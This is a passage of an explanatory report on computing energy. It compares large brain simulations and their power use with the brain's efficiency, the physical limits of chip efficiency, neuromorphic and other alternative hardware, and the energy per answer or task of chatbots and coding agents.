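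Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 petaflop/s for that simulation, about 1.5 percent of the peak speed of the nodes it used. If both figures are for the same run, each simulated second took about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP. A human brain has about 9,600 times as many neurons, so simulating it the same way in real time would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, a fifth of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for this level of detail.

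The Jülich group wants to simulate a network the size of the human cortex on JUPITER. So far, Golosio and colleagues have run 230 million simple neurons with 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. To predict what larger networks would need, they had four GPUs build their share of such a network without building the rest. These tests measured memory use and setup time, but not how fast the network would run. They project from these results that JUPITER could hold about 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, with information stored for each synapse. Futurism reported that the team had already demonstrated this on JUPITER, but the paper contains only the projection.

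The group reports that a much smaller model runs 15 times slower than real time. The model represents 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex, using a square millimetre of tissue for each.

The table compares the runs. Its power figures are IT power during LINPACK, scaled down by the share of nodes used if a run didn't use the whole machine. A brain simulation may draw less power than LINPACK.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Cell model | Hardware | Slowdown | Power (megawatts) |
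|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, K computer | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Simple | 82,944 processors | 2,400 | 12.7 |
| Human brain, Fudan | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Simple | 14,012 GPUs | 65–119 | Unknown |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | Many compartments | 145,728 nodes | 32 | About 27 |
| Macaque visual areas, Jülich | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Simple | 32 GPUs | 15 | Unknown |
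| Human brain, LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Simple | 18,432 nodes | Unknown | About 34 |

### Energy for one second of activity

Multiplying a machine's power by its slowdown gives the power it would need to run the same simulation in real time, if it could use more hardware with no loss of efficiency. Dividing by the share of a brain it simulated gives the power for a whole brain. For K, the calculation is:

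12.7 megawatts × 2,400 ÷ 0.02 = about 1.5 terawatts

That is more than 40 percent of the world's average electricity generation, and about 76 billion times the 20 watts a brain uses. RIKEN says the simulation covered 1 percent of the brain, which would double the result.

Any figure for the Fudan model's power use is a guess. If each GPU and its part of the server drew 400 watts, the cluster would use 5.6 megawatts. Multiplying by the slowdown of 65 gives about 360 megawatts, or 18 million times a brain's power. The improvement over K comes partly from newer chips, but the Fudan simulation was also simpler. It used time steps ten times as long and about a tenth as many synapses per neuron, and its synapses did not learn.

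The mouse simulation does worse than K on this measure because each of its cells takes much more calculation. Scaled up to the number of neurons in a human brain, it would need about 8 terawatts.

For the LineShine run, only the total energy can be estimated. At 34 megawatts, 2,900 seconds of calculation use about 28,000 kilowatt-hours, enough to power a human brain for almost 160 years.

These ratios are far larger than the thousandfold gap per operation between LineShine and a brain that performs 10^15 operations per second. The simulations use only about 1 percent of a machine's peak speed, and they reproduce the cells themselves, not just what the cells achieve.

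### Why a network of brain size does not think

A brain's abilities depend on which neurons connect and how strongly, and nobody has measured this for a human brain. On K, the researchers connected the neurons at random. The Fudan team used scans of one of its own members, which divide the brain into cubes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) reports that each cube measures 3 millimetres on each side. An average cube of cortex in the model contains more than 800,000 neurons. The scans suggest how strongly two cubes are connected, but not in which direction signals travel. The program has to choose the connections between individual neurons at random.

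After the team adjusted the Fudan model's synapses to fit functional MRI scans of the resting subject, the simulated signals had a correlation of 0.93 with the real ones. But functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, which reflect the average activity of many neurons. The team also made the adjustments on a network of only 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each, and found that larger networks gave highly consistent signals. A good match is therefore weak evidence that the full-size network is wired correctly.

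They also tested the model on a visual task, in which the same person looked at pictures in the scanner and rated how pleasant they were. The researchers used the scans to work out what input the person's visual cortex had received, and fed that, rather than the pictures themselves, into the corresponding part of the model. Across the whole brain, the average correlation between simulated and real signals was 0.53. The team then used a separate formula, fitted to the real brain's activity, to predict the ratings from the model's activity, with a correlation of 0.575 over 30 trials. This suggests that signals spread through the model in a partly realistic way, but not that the model could see or judge a picture.

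EfficientNet-B2, the image-recognition program in Carlsmith's estimate, classifies ten pictures a second using 10^10 FLOP/s. None of these simulations has been shown to classify pictures, although the LineShine run sustained more than two million times as many FLOP/s. EfficientNet-B2 has far fewer connections than a brain, but training has set their strengths for recognizing images.

A brain-sized simulation might in principle learn its connections from experience, as a child does. The synapses in the Fudan and LineShine models have fixed strengths, and Feng and colleagues say that too little is known about learning across the whole brain to include it reliably. Learning would also be slow, since a simulation running 65 times slower than real time would take 650 years to gain ten years of experience.

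Researchers have mapped the connections of a whole fruit-fly brain. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a model built from this map, with about 100,000 simple neurons and 50 million synapses. At 24 bytes each, the synapses would take up 1.2 gigabytes, which fits easily in a laptop's memory. The modellers used it to predict which neurons make a fly start feeding when it tastes sugar, and experiments supported many of the predictions. For this purpose, a map of the real wiring was more useful than a supercomputer. But the map doesn't directly give the strengths of the synapses, so the modellers had to estimate them.

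Mapping larger brains is slow. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a plan to map a mouse brain that would have used 20 electron microscopes for about five years, as part of a project lasting up to 17 years. Newer methods might reduce the whole project to about five years and $100 million.

A measured map would also make a simulation harder to run. CerebroSim can save memory by recreating random synapses from a formula each time a neuron fires, instead of storing them. In a test on 144 nodes, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 percent of the original amount. Recreating synapses works because the program generates the connections itself and never changes them. Measured connections have no such formula, so a computer would have to store them. LineShine has about 13 petabytes of memory. That is enough for 10^14 synapses at about 100 bytes each, as on K, but not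 enough for 10^15 even at 24 bytes each.

Thomas Nowotny, who develops brain-simulation software at the University of Sussex, says in the New Scientist article *We're about to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer* that making a simulation the size of a brain is not the same as simulating the brain. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute made a similar point to GeekWire about the mouse simulation, saying it was not necessarily "complete or accurate". He thinks simulations on the scale of a monkey brain are now technically possible, but that making them realistic will take much more experimental data.

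### Why researchers run them

The K simulation tested software and hardware, and its makers did not expect it to reveal anything new about the brain. They wanted tools that other scientists could use on anything from a laptop to a supercomputer.

There are also scientific reasons to simulate large networks. A neuron in the cortex receives only about half its inputs from nearby neurons, according to Kunkel and colleagues. A model of one small region has to replace the other half with random or constant signals, while a larger model can generate more of these inputs itself. Many mental tasks also involve several distant regions. Diesmann argues that large networks have abilities that small ones lack, which researchers can study only by building large networks.

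A simulation also lets researchers observe every cell and change one thing at a time, which they cannot do in a living person. The Allen Institute hopes to study how seizures spread and how brain diseases develop. Feng and colleagues compared normal and epileptic versions of their model. In a sample of 5,638 neurons, the epileptic version fired in more irregular clusters, and its inhibitory cells, which normally restrain the others, followed those changes less closely. The researchers eventually hope to screen drugs with the model, but it would first have to predict the effects of known drugs correctly.

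A less detailed model may be enough for some of these questions. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* describes a simulation of one human hemisphere, with millions of neurons, that needs about 200 core-hours to simulate ten seconds of activity. The review argues for models that calculate the average activity of groups of neurons. These models run much faster but still let researchers study how a change at the cells' receptors affects the rest of the brain.

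## How far can computers close the energy gap?

In 2013 Tianhe-2 performed about 1.9 billion 64-bit operations per joule on LINPACK, not counting cooling. On the same test, El Capitan now performs 61 billion, or 32 times as many, and LineShine performs 52 billion, or 27 times as many. El Capitan joined the TOP500 list about eleven years after Tianhe-2, so efficiency rose by about 35 percent a year between the two. LineShine joined thirteen years after Tianhe-2, which works out to about 29 percent a year. At that pace, LineShine's successors would match the efficiency of a brain that performs 10^15 operations per second around the middle of the century, though physical limits may end the trend before then.

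### The record so far

The regular doubling of the number of operations computers can perform per joule is known as Koomey's law. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a doubling time of 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and 2.7 years since then. This means that efficiency gains slowed from about 100-fold per decade to about 13-fold.

AI supercomputers have done slightly better. Their peak 16-bit speed per watt grew 1.34-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, Pilz and colleagues found, which doubles it every 2.4 years. Almost all of this gain came from more efficient chips. The rest of the machine offers little room for improvement, as LineShine shows. Its processor has a peak of 60.3 × 10^12 64-bit operations per second at 690 watts, according to Cozma's *TOP500 at ISC’26* (2026). That is 87 billion operations per joule, and the whole machine already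 achieves 60 percent of this. Even with perfect software, and a network and memory that used no power, LineShine would be only 1.7 times as efficient as it is now.

The Green500 ranks supercomputers by the number of operations they perform per joule on the LINPACK benchmark. In November 2014 the leader was L-CSC, a German machine that performed 5.3 billion operations per joule. KAIROS, at the University of Toulouse, took first place in November 2025 with 73.3 billion, according to TOP500 (2025), and still led in June 2026. The leader's efficiency thus rose about 14-fold in eleven years, or about 27 percent a year.

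Nearly all of the improvement in energy efficiency came before 2025. JEDI, a test system for JUPITER, reached 72.7 billion operations per joule in TOP500's November 2024 list, and the record rose by less than 1 percent over the next year and a half. JEDI and KAIROS use the same Nvidia chip, the GH200, and newer AI chips do worse on this test because they have less 64-bit circuitry. In TOP500's June 2026 table, a Taiwanese machine with Nvidia's B200 chips performs 31.5 billion operations per joule, slightly fewer than the 32.2 billion performed by Leonardo, whose chips are two generations older.

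Small machines also have an advantage in the ranking. KAIROS, which draws only 46 kilowatts, performs 73.3 billion operations per joule, while JUPITER, which has the same chips but draws 15.8 megawatts, performs 63.3 billion. Tuning matters as well. Dividing KAIROS's listed speed by its listed power gives only about 66 billion, so the higher figure probably comes from a separate run with energy-saving settings. Machines built from H100s range from 31 to 68 billion, a difference as large as the gain from some new generations of chips.

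### Why the voltage stopped falling

Switching a circuit takes energy in proportion to its capacitance and to the square of its voltage. For decades, engineers reduced both by making transistors smaller. If every dimension of a circuit and its voltage shrink to 70 percent, the energy per switch falls to 0.7 × 0.7², or about 34 percent. If the voltage stays the same, the energy falls only to 70 percent. Supply voltages fell from about 5 volts in the 1980s to about 1 volt in the mid-2000s, but have since fallen only to about 0.7 volts.

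The obstacle to lowering the supply voltage was leakage, the current that flows through a transistor even when it is switched off. When engineers lower the supply voltage, they must also lower the threshold voltage at which a transistor switches on, or the transistor becomes slow. Each 60-millivolt cut in the threshold raises leakage about tenfold. Ho and colleagues cite measurements in which leakage grew from 0.01 percent of switching power to about 10 percent as transistor features shrank from 1,000 to 100 nanometres. Forecasters in the early 2000s expected leakage to become the largest part of a processor's power consumption.

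A new transistor shape, the FinFET, prevented this in the 2010s. Its gate, the part that turns the transistor on and off, wraps around three sides of the channel that carries the current, so it can shut the current off more completely. If each of an H100's 80 billion transistors leaked at the older rate that Ho and colleagues cite, the chip would lose 520 watts. At the rate they cite from one study of FinFETs, it would lose about 0.01 watts. But the 60-millivolt rule applies to FinFETs too, so they did not let voltage fall as it once had.

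In theory, a transistor can work on 36 millivolts, but it would then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. In tests, multiplier circuits used the least energy at about 0.2 volts, because below that leakage wasted more energy than the lower voltage saved. Other engineers put the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, with 0.2 volts needed to limit leakage and another 0.3 to drive enough current. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would halve the switching energy. Lowering it to 0.2 volts would cut that energy to about a twelfth, but the chip would be much slower.

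### Which gains can continue

Smaller transistors will probably contribute little. A chip uses much of its energy to charge wires, and their capacitance has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since 2007. The industry's 2022 roadmap forecasts no reduction for 15 years. It also forecasts that the distance between neighbouring transistor gates will fall only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, and that the voltage will fall to about 0.6 volts. If the wires shorten in proportion to the gate spacing, these changes would cut the energy for charging them by a factor of 1.7. If efficiency improved by 30 percent a year, it would rise about fiftyfold over the same 15 years, so most of that gain would have to come from something other than smaller transistors.

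Lower precision has brought the largest recent gains, but these gains cannot continue for long. Going from 64 to 8 bits improves the H100's efficiency about 28-fold. After 8 bits, only three more halvings are possible, to 4, 2 and 1. Each halving would cut an ideal multiplier's energy use to a quarter, but Nvidia's newer Rubin chip only doubles its peak speed when it goes from 8 to 4 bits. AI models also lose accuracy when the precision is too low.

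Specialised circuits offer more room to save energy. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles per second and performs 989 × 10^12 16-bit operations per second. That is about 148,000 transistors for every operation it completes per cycle. Ho and colleagues guess that at least a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, or nearly 50,000 per operation, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. The remaining transistors control the calculation, move data and make the chip useful for many kinds of program. A chip designed for a single AI model could do without some of them, but it would lose much of its value if developers changed the model's design.

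### How much ordinary chips can still gain

Nearly all of today's chips use a type of circuit called CMOS. Ho and colleagues estimated the greatest efficiency such chips could reach by adding up the energy for transistors and wires:

energy per operation = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and N is the number of transistors that must switch for one operation. The second part covers the wires, one of which is charged each time a transistor switches. Here c is capacitance per metre, L is the average wire length and V is the voltage.

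The researchers based N on a 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors. Typically only a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in any clock cycle, so their lowest value for N was 30. Their highest was 3,000, to allow for control circuits. They then calculated the number of operations per joule for many random combinations of N, wire lengths from 12.5 to 190 nanometres, and voltages from 0.1 to 0.6 volts. The average, on a logarithmic scale, was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule.

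A multiplier's energy grows roughly with the square of its precision, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule. An H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12, which leaves room for a gain of about 200-fold. One standard deviation in this estimate is a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

At 8 bits, the central estimate is about 1.2 × 10^15 operations per joule. That would be 24 times as efficient as a brain that performs Carlsmith's 10^15 operations per second, and more than twice as efficient as one that performs Kurzweil's 10^16. A brain that performs 10^17, the top of Carlsmith's range, would still be about four times as efficient as the chips. Counting only arithmetic, ordinary chips could therefore match the brain's efficiency across most of Carlsmith's range.

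The outlook is less encouraging once memory is included. The model counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits, because the researchers wanted an upper limit. With current memory, a program that fetches each number for a single use cannot exceed about 7 × 10^10 operations per joule, however efficient the arithmetic becomes. Chips that serve one user at a time would therefore benefit more from better memory than from better transistors.

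### How long the gains would take

The table shows how long several improvements would take at the two recent rates.

| Improvement | At 34% a year | Doubling every 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7-fold | 7 years | 8 years |
| 20-fold | 10 years | 12 years |
| 200-fold | 18 years | 21 years |
| 1,000-fold | 24 years | 27 years |

At its 8-bit peak, an H100 chip would need to be slightly less than 20 times as energy-efficient to match a brain that performs 10^15 operations per second. The H100 came out in 2022, so if efficiency improves by 34 percent a year, its successors would match the brain in about 2032. A Rubin site needs about a sevenfold improvement at the same precision and would get there in about 2033. Both dates assume that the chips always run at peak speed. If the brain performs 10^16 operations per second, both dates would be about eight years later.

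The thousandfold gap for LineShine, measured in sustained 64-bit operations, is harder to close. Based on Ho and colleagues' scaling, the central estimate of the limit for 64-bit arithmetic is about 1.8 × 10^13 operations per joule, only 350 times LineShine's efficiency. Unless the true limit is higher, ordinary 64-bit machines could not become a thousand times as efficient as LineShine.

The trend could break much sooner. Moving to lower precision made AI chips much more efficient, and a 34 percent yearly gain will be hard to sustain once that move is complete. Manufacturers can also stop improving their chips for a particular kind of arithmetic, as the recent standstill in the Green500 shows. But better software could save energy on any chip by cutting the number of operations a task requires.

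A limit on operations per joule would eventually limit how cheap computing can become. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^7 joules. Even if chips were free, that dollar would pay for only about 10^22 16-bit operations on a chip at the central estimate of the limit.

### Why circuits stay far above the Landauer limit

The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for a 16-bit operation, over 200 million times as much. Better engineering can close only part of this gap.

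Some of the extra energy keeps the chip reliable. Heat makes the charges in a circuit move at random, which can flip a bit. The chance of a flip is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. At the Landauer limit, E is kT × ln 2, so the chance is one half. If a tenth of an H100's transistors switch each clock cycle, that adds up to about 10^24 switches a day. To keep errors to about one a day, E has to be about 55 kT, or 80 times the Landauer limit.

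Charging the wires adds much more energy. Ho and colleagues estimate that each switch in an H100 charges about 240 nanometres of wire on average. At 0.7 volts, this takes about 2.4 × 10^-17 joules, or 8,000 times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy for erasing one bit. A multiplication needs many switches, from 30 for the most efficient 4-bit circuit to thousands in a practical chip. Even at the central limit for CMOS, a 4-bit operation would use about 70,000 times the Landauer limit.

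### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate two features of the brain. They store connection strengths in small memories beside the circuits that use them, and they calculate only when a spike arrives.

Intel's Hala Point, which went to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in 2024, has 1,152 such chips and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel gives its speed as 380 trillion synaptic operations per second, each handling one spike at one synapse. That comes to about 7 picojoules per signal, compared with 26 for IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 and about 0.17 in the human cortex.

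Intel also advertises more than 15 × 10^12 8-bit operations per joule for Hala Point, twice the peak of a Rubin site. For that test, Intel removed 90% of a network's connections and kept only 10% of its neurons active. The total seems to include operations that the chip skipped. Counting each synaptic operation as one multiplication and one addition gives only about 0.3 × 10^12 operations per joule, a tenth of the H100's peak. Skipping operations is an advantage only for networks that still work after losing most of their connections and activity.

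SpiNNaker, developed at the University of Manchester, uses large numbers of small general-purpose processors that exchange spikes. In 2018 a team that included Diesmann ran the same model of 77,000 cortical neurons on SpiNNaker and on an ordinary computer cluster. Each used about 6 microjoules per signal. James Knight and Thomas Nowotny then ran the model on GPUs using less than one microjoule per signal. SpiNNaker2, designed with the Technical University of Dresden, was meant to be at least ten times as efficient as the original, which would make it roughly as efficient as those GPUs. In 2025 Sandia installed a SpiNNaker2 machine that can simulate about 175 million neurons. SpiNNcloud, the company that sells the machines, claims they are 18 times as efficient as GPU systems, but such ratios depend heavily on the task.

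The table compares energy per signal, or per multiplication and addition in an AI chip.

| System | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Human cortex | 0.17 |
| H100 at its 8-bit peak, each number used many times | 0.7 |
| Hala Point at full speed | 7 |
| TrueNorth | 26 |
| H100, each number fetched for a single use | at least 29 |
| Fudan's simulation of a human brain on GPUs | about 1 million |
| Original SpiNNaker, cortical model | about 6 million |

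The Fudan figure assumes 400 watts for each GPU and its share of the server. The simulations use much more energy because they also update cells and keep track of time, and because their processors consume much of that energy while waiting. A chip's lowest energy per signal is therefore a poor guide to how much energy a whole brain model would need.

Neuron counts are even less useful. In 2025 China's Zhejiang University presented Darwin Monkey, a machine with more than 2 billion artificial neurons that draws about 2,000 watts. Scaled up to the 86 billion neurons of a human brain, it would need 86 kilowatts, about 4,300 times a brain's power. But it has only about 100 billion synapses, so matching the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 would take 2 to 20 megawatts, or 100,000 to a million times a brain's power.

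Neuromorphic chips do best when data arrives piece by piece and the answer is needed immediately. In 2024 Svea Marie Meyer and colleagues ran a small model for sequences of data on Loihi 2, the chip in Hala Point, and on a small Nvidia computer. Loihi 2 used a thousandth as much energy as the Nvidia computer when both processed the data one step at a time, but the Nvidia computer performed better when it could process whole sequences at once. The advantage of Loihi 2 was also much smaller with language models. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues reported that a specially adapted model on Loihi 2 used half as much energy as comparable models on a small GPU.

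These results fit the energy figures above. Hala Point uses about a quarter as much energy as an H100 that fetches every number for a single use, but ten times as much as one that uses each number many times. AI companies can usually reuse numbers in this way by combining requests from many users, so GPUs suit most of their work. GPUs also run existing software, and developers can train models on them with standard methods. Those methods adjust a network through small, smooth changes, which are hard to apply to spiking neurons because a neuron either fires or doesn't. Neuromorphic chips are more promising in a hearing aid or a robot that responds to one person than in a data centre, because these devices have no other users' requests to combine.

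### Computing inside memory

Other chips keep ordinary AI models but do the arithmetic where the numbers are stored. In the analogue version, each memory cell stores a number as its conductance, meaning how easily it lets current through. The chip applies voltages to the rows of a grid of cells, and the current in each column is:

I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + G₃V₃ + ...

Each cell in the grid multiplies its conductance by the voltage on its row, and the resulting currents add up in the column's wire. The grid performs thousands of multiplications and additions at once without moving the stored numbers.

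In 2023 IBM researchers demonstrated a chip with 35 million cells of this kind. It ran speech-recognition models with nearly the accuracy of ordinary hardware and reached up to 12.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, over four times the H100's 8-bit peak. That figure leaves out some of the digital work that a full system needs. The chip has to convert its inputs to voltages and its outputs back to digital numbers, which takes energy and space. The stored values also drift. Writing new values takes much more energy than reading them, so the method suits running finished models better than training new ones.

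IBM's NorthPole avoids these problems by using digital arithmetic and placing memory beside each of its 256 cores. In 2024 IBM ran a language model with 3 billion stored numbers on 16 of these chips. IBM reported that they were about 73 times as energy-efficient as the GPU that came closest to their response time. This comparison is close to the worst case for GPUs, because a GPU that had to respond so quickly could not serve many users at once. Each NorthPole chip has only 224 megabytes of memory for its cores, against 80 gigabytes for an H100 GPU, so a model with a trillion 4-bit numbers would need more than 2,000 chips.

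### Light and reversible circuits

An optical chip can multiply by dimming a beam of light and add by letting several beams fall on one detector. Sending light further across a chip takes little extra energy because there is no wire to charge. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter described a processor that ran existing image and language models this way, with accuracy close to that of ordinary chips. It performed 65.5 × 10^12 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts. That is about 0.8 × 10^12 operations per joule, compared with 1.4 × 10^12 for an H100 at the same precision.

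The electronics around the optical parts use up much of the energy that the optics save. Data arrives from electronic memory, so the processor has to convert it into light and convert the results back into digital numbers. Optical components are also far larger than transistors, because they can't be much smaller than the wavelength of light. Light has a clearer advantage in carrying data between chips, where electrical wires are long.

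Reversible circuits would remove a limit that Ho and colleagues took for granted. An ordinary chip turns the whole charge on a wire into heat at every switch. If the voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, the heat is only about:

C × V² × (R × C / t)

Here C is the capacitance and R the resistance of the circuit. Charging the circuit ten times more slowly cuts the heat to about a tenth. The circuit can then return most of the charge to the power supply if it also avoids erasing information, usually by running the calculation backwards. Such chips could in principle go below both the CMOS limit and the Landauer limit.

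Practical savings are still small. In 2025 the British company Vaire Computing reported recovering energy this way in a test chip, but the chip's simple circuits saved less than half of their energy. A larger processor would need a new design to keep signals synchronized when they take different routes through it. Slow switching is also expensive. If chips ran at a tenth of the speed, an AI site would need ten times as many of them to do the same work. In return, it would save at most its spending on electricity, which is 7 percent of its yearly cost.

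## Does AI as capable as a person need a whole supercomputer?

Developers need a huge machine to train an AI model, but the finished model can run on a few chips, and each copy can answer many people at once. So a supercomputer's size makes an ability impractical only if each user needs the whole machine.

Whether current models are as capable as a person depends on the task. In 2026 an OpenAI model clearly beat leading human programmers at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*. A year earlier the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak had narrowly beaten OpenAI's entry. A reader can't tell from a contest result how many chips the model used, and a company may use far more computing power in a contest than it does to serve a customer. Outside contests, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT already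 had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026).

### One training run, many copies

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is one of the few recent models with a detailed estimate of its training energy. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run used 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The 200,000 chips that Colossus had in March 2025 would have to run nonstop for about 51 days to do this much work. Epoch AI's estimate is rough because it relies on vague public statements by xAI.

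Running a finished model takes far less computation than training it. Ostrovsky puts a recent training run at around 10^26 operations and a chatbot's response at about 10^14, so one run takes as much computation as a trillion responses. A brain that performs Carlsmith's 10^15 operations per second would perform 10^14 in a tenth of a second. If a person spent 20 minutes writing the same reply, their brain would perform 1.2 × 10^18 operations, or 12,000 times as many as the chatbot. For short replies, at least, this supports Muehlhauser's suggestion that a design unlike the brain's could need much less computing power. The comparison is a little unfair because the brain also uses some of those operations for seeing, hearing and keeping the body upright.

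### How many people one server can serve

Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but one version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 stores 405 billion numbers. At 8 bits each, they take up 405 gigabytes. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, which leaves 235 for the users' conversations.

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps intermediate results for every token in a conversation so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, give a formula for the size of this store. With one byte per value and Llama's 126 layers, it becomes:

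2 × 126 layers × 1,024 values × 1 byte = about 258,000 bytes per token

A conversation of 4,000 tokens, or about 3,000 words, therefore takes up about a gigabyte, and the server has room for 200 of them.

To write one token for one user, the chips must read all 405 gigabytes of the model. This takes about 15 milliseconds, so a lone user could get at most 66 tokens per second. To write one token for each of 200 users in a batch, the chips still read the model only once. They also read 200 gigabytes of conversations, which brings the reading time to 23 milliseconds, and the arithmetic takes about 26 milliseconds at 40 percent of peak speed. Even if the chips did the reading and the arithmetic one after the other, each user would get 20 tokens per second, several times faster than most people read. The server's total output would rise from 66 to about 4,000 tokens per second.

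A rack with four such servers could write answers for 800 people at once. But people spend much of a conversation reading and typing. If each person were waiting for an answer a fifth of the time, the rack could serve 4,000 people, provided it moved idle conversations to cheaper memory.

At Colossus's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the server draws 12 kilowatts. That is 60 watts for each answer in progress, as much as three human brains use. An answer of 300 tokens takes 15 seconds and uses about 0.25 watt-hours. These figures assume a busy server, which is the best case, and newer models may be larger. But even a model ten times the size would fit in the memory of 51 H100s, a tiny part of Colossus.

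### Energy for a chatbot's answer

Google's measurements for its Gemini assistant are close to that figure. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) gives 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours of this, and the servers' ordinary processors and memory used 0.06. Idle spare machines and cooling accounted for most of the rest. A narrower method, similar to those in earlier studies, gives only 0.10 watt-hours. The match with the Llama example is partly luck, since Google uses its own chips and doesn't publish Gemini's size. Some prompts also use far more energy than the median.

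A brain runs for 43 seconds on 0.24 watt-hours. Ostrovsky gives a higher figure of about 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That would run a brain for almost two minutes.

In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published energy estimates from 13 sources and adjusted them all to include servers and cooling but exclude training and idle machines. The table also shows how long a 20-watt brain could run on the same energy.

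| Use of AI | Energy (watt-hours) | Range | Running time for a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 1 minute |
| Answer with long reasoning | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 14 minutes |
| Question about a text of 100,000 tokens | 40 | – | 2 hours |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 7.5 hours |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 4.5 days |

The figure for a short answer is the most reliable, because five independent estimates for ordinary chat systems agree to within a factor of 1.8. The reasoning figure is less reliable, because nine of the ten estimates behind it come from a single modelling study.

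### Why agents use so much more

An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, for example by writing code, running it, reading the results and trying again. The figure of 150 watt-hours per task comes from Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, in which the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather describes a record of his own use. In eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts into the coding agent Claude Code, which ran the model more than 14,000 times and processed 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that this took 170 kilowatt-hours, with a range of 70 to 330.

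About 96 percent of those tokens were text the agent was rereading, because at every step an agent goes back over the instructions, files and results it has collected so far. Rereading a token takes less energy than processing it for the first time, but nobody outside the companies knows how much less. Hausfather assumed it takes a tenth of the energy, because the companies charge a tenth of the price for reread tokens.

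Vartziotis and colleagues studied 752 tasks that one engineer gave to Claude Code over ten weeks. Their method, which counts the energy used for rereading text, gives a total of about 250 kilowatt-hours, or 330 watt-hours per task. An existing method that counts only the text a model writes gives about 10 kilowatt-hours, or 13 watt-hours per task. Neither method has been checked against metered energy for such long texts. Per token, their higher estimate is about five times Hausfather's, so the energy for an agent's task could easily be several times higher or lower than 150 watt-hours.

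Long texts also make batching harder. In a typical request from that engineer, the model reread about 153,000 tokens. On the Llama server, a conversation of that length would take up 40 gigabytes, so the server could handle five users at once instead of 200. Many newer models reduce the problem by storing less for each token. The engineer could also have cleared old text more often. Vartziotis and colleagues calculate that starting every task in a new conversation would have cut energy use by about 60 percent.

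Some agent requests use much less energy. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites International Energy Agency estimates of 1.1 watt-hours for a standard agent request and about 50 watt-hours for one with reasoning, counting only the energy used by the GPUs.

An agent that has a machine to itself does not benefit from batching. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) tested a coding agent with 27 billion stored numbers, running one task at a time on a server with two GPUs. The server drew 1,406 watts on average, about as much as 70 brains, and the GPUs used only 56 percent of that.

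### AI and people on the same task

In *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) compared the carbon emissions of AI systems with those of people. They assumed that a writer produces 300 words an hour, so a 250-word page takes 50 minutes. They assigned the page 50 minutes' worth of the writer's total emissions, including those from home, food and travel. That comes to about 1,400 grams of carbon dioxide for an American and 180 for an Indian. They estimated 2.2 grams for a ChatGPT query, of which 1.84 came from training.

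They conclude that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less than a person per page of writing. For an illustration, which they assume takes a person 3.2 hours, the ratio is 310 to 2,900. The highest ratios for writing don't quite follow from their inputs. For an American writer and ChatGPT, they state a ratio of 1,100, but dividing 1,400 grams by 2.2 grams gives about 640. The difference may be because one query can produce more than a page.

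A more serious objection is that writers still eat, heat their homes and travel when a machine writes the page, so the machine's emissions are added to theirs. The writer's laptop does use less electricity, and by Tomlinson and colleagues' figures 50 minutes on a laptop causes 27 grams of emissions. Compared with the laptop alone, AI still causes lower emissions, but by a factor of about 12.

Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024) defend counting a share of the emissions from the person's whole life in *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*. They argue that employers effectively rent part of that life, so the emissions during working hours belong to the work. Three of the four researchers also worked on the earlier paper, so this is not an independent check. Their argument is a reasonable way to divide emissions among industries, but a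 company can't use it to work out how much emissions would change if it switched to AI.

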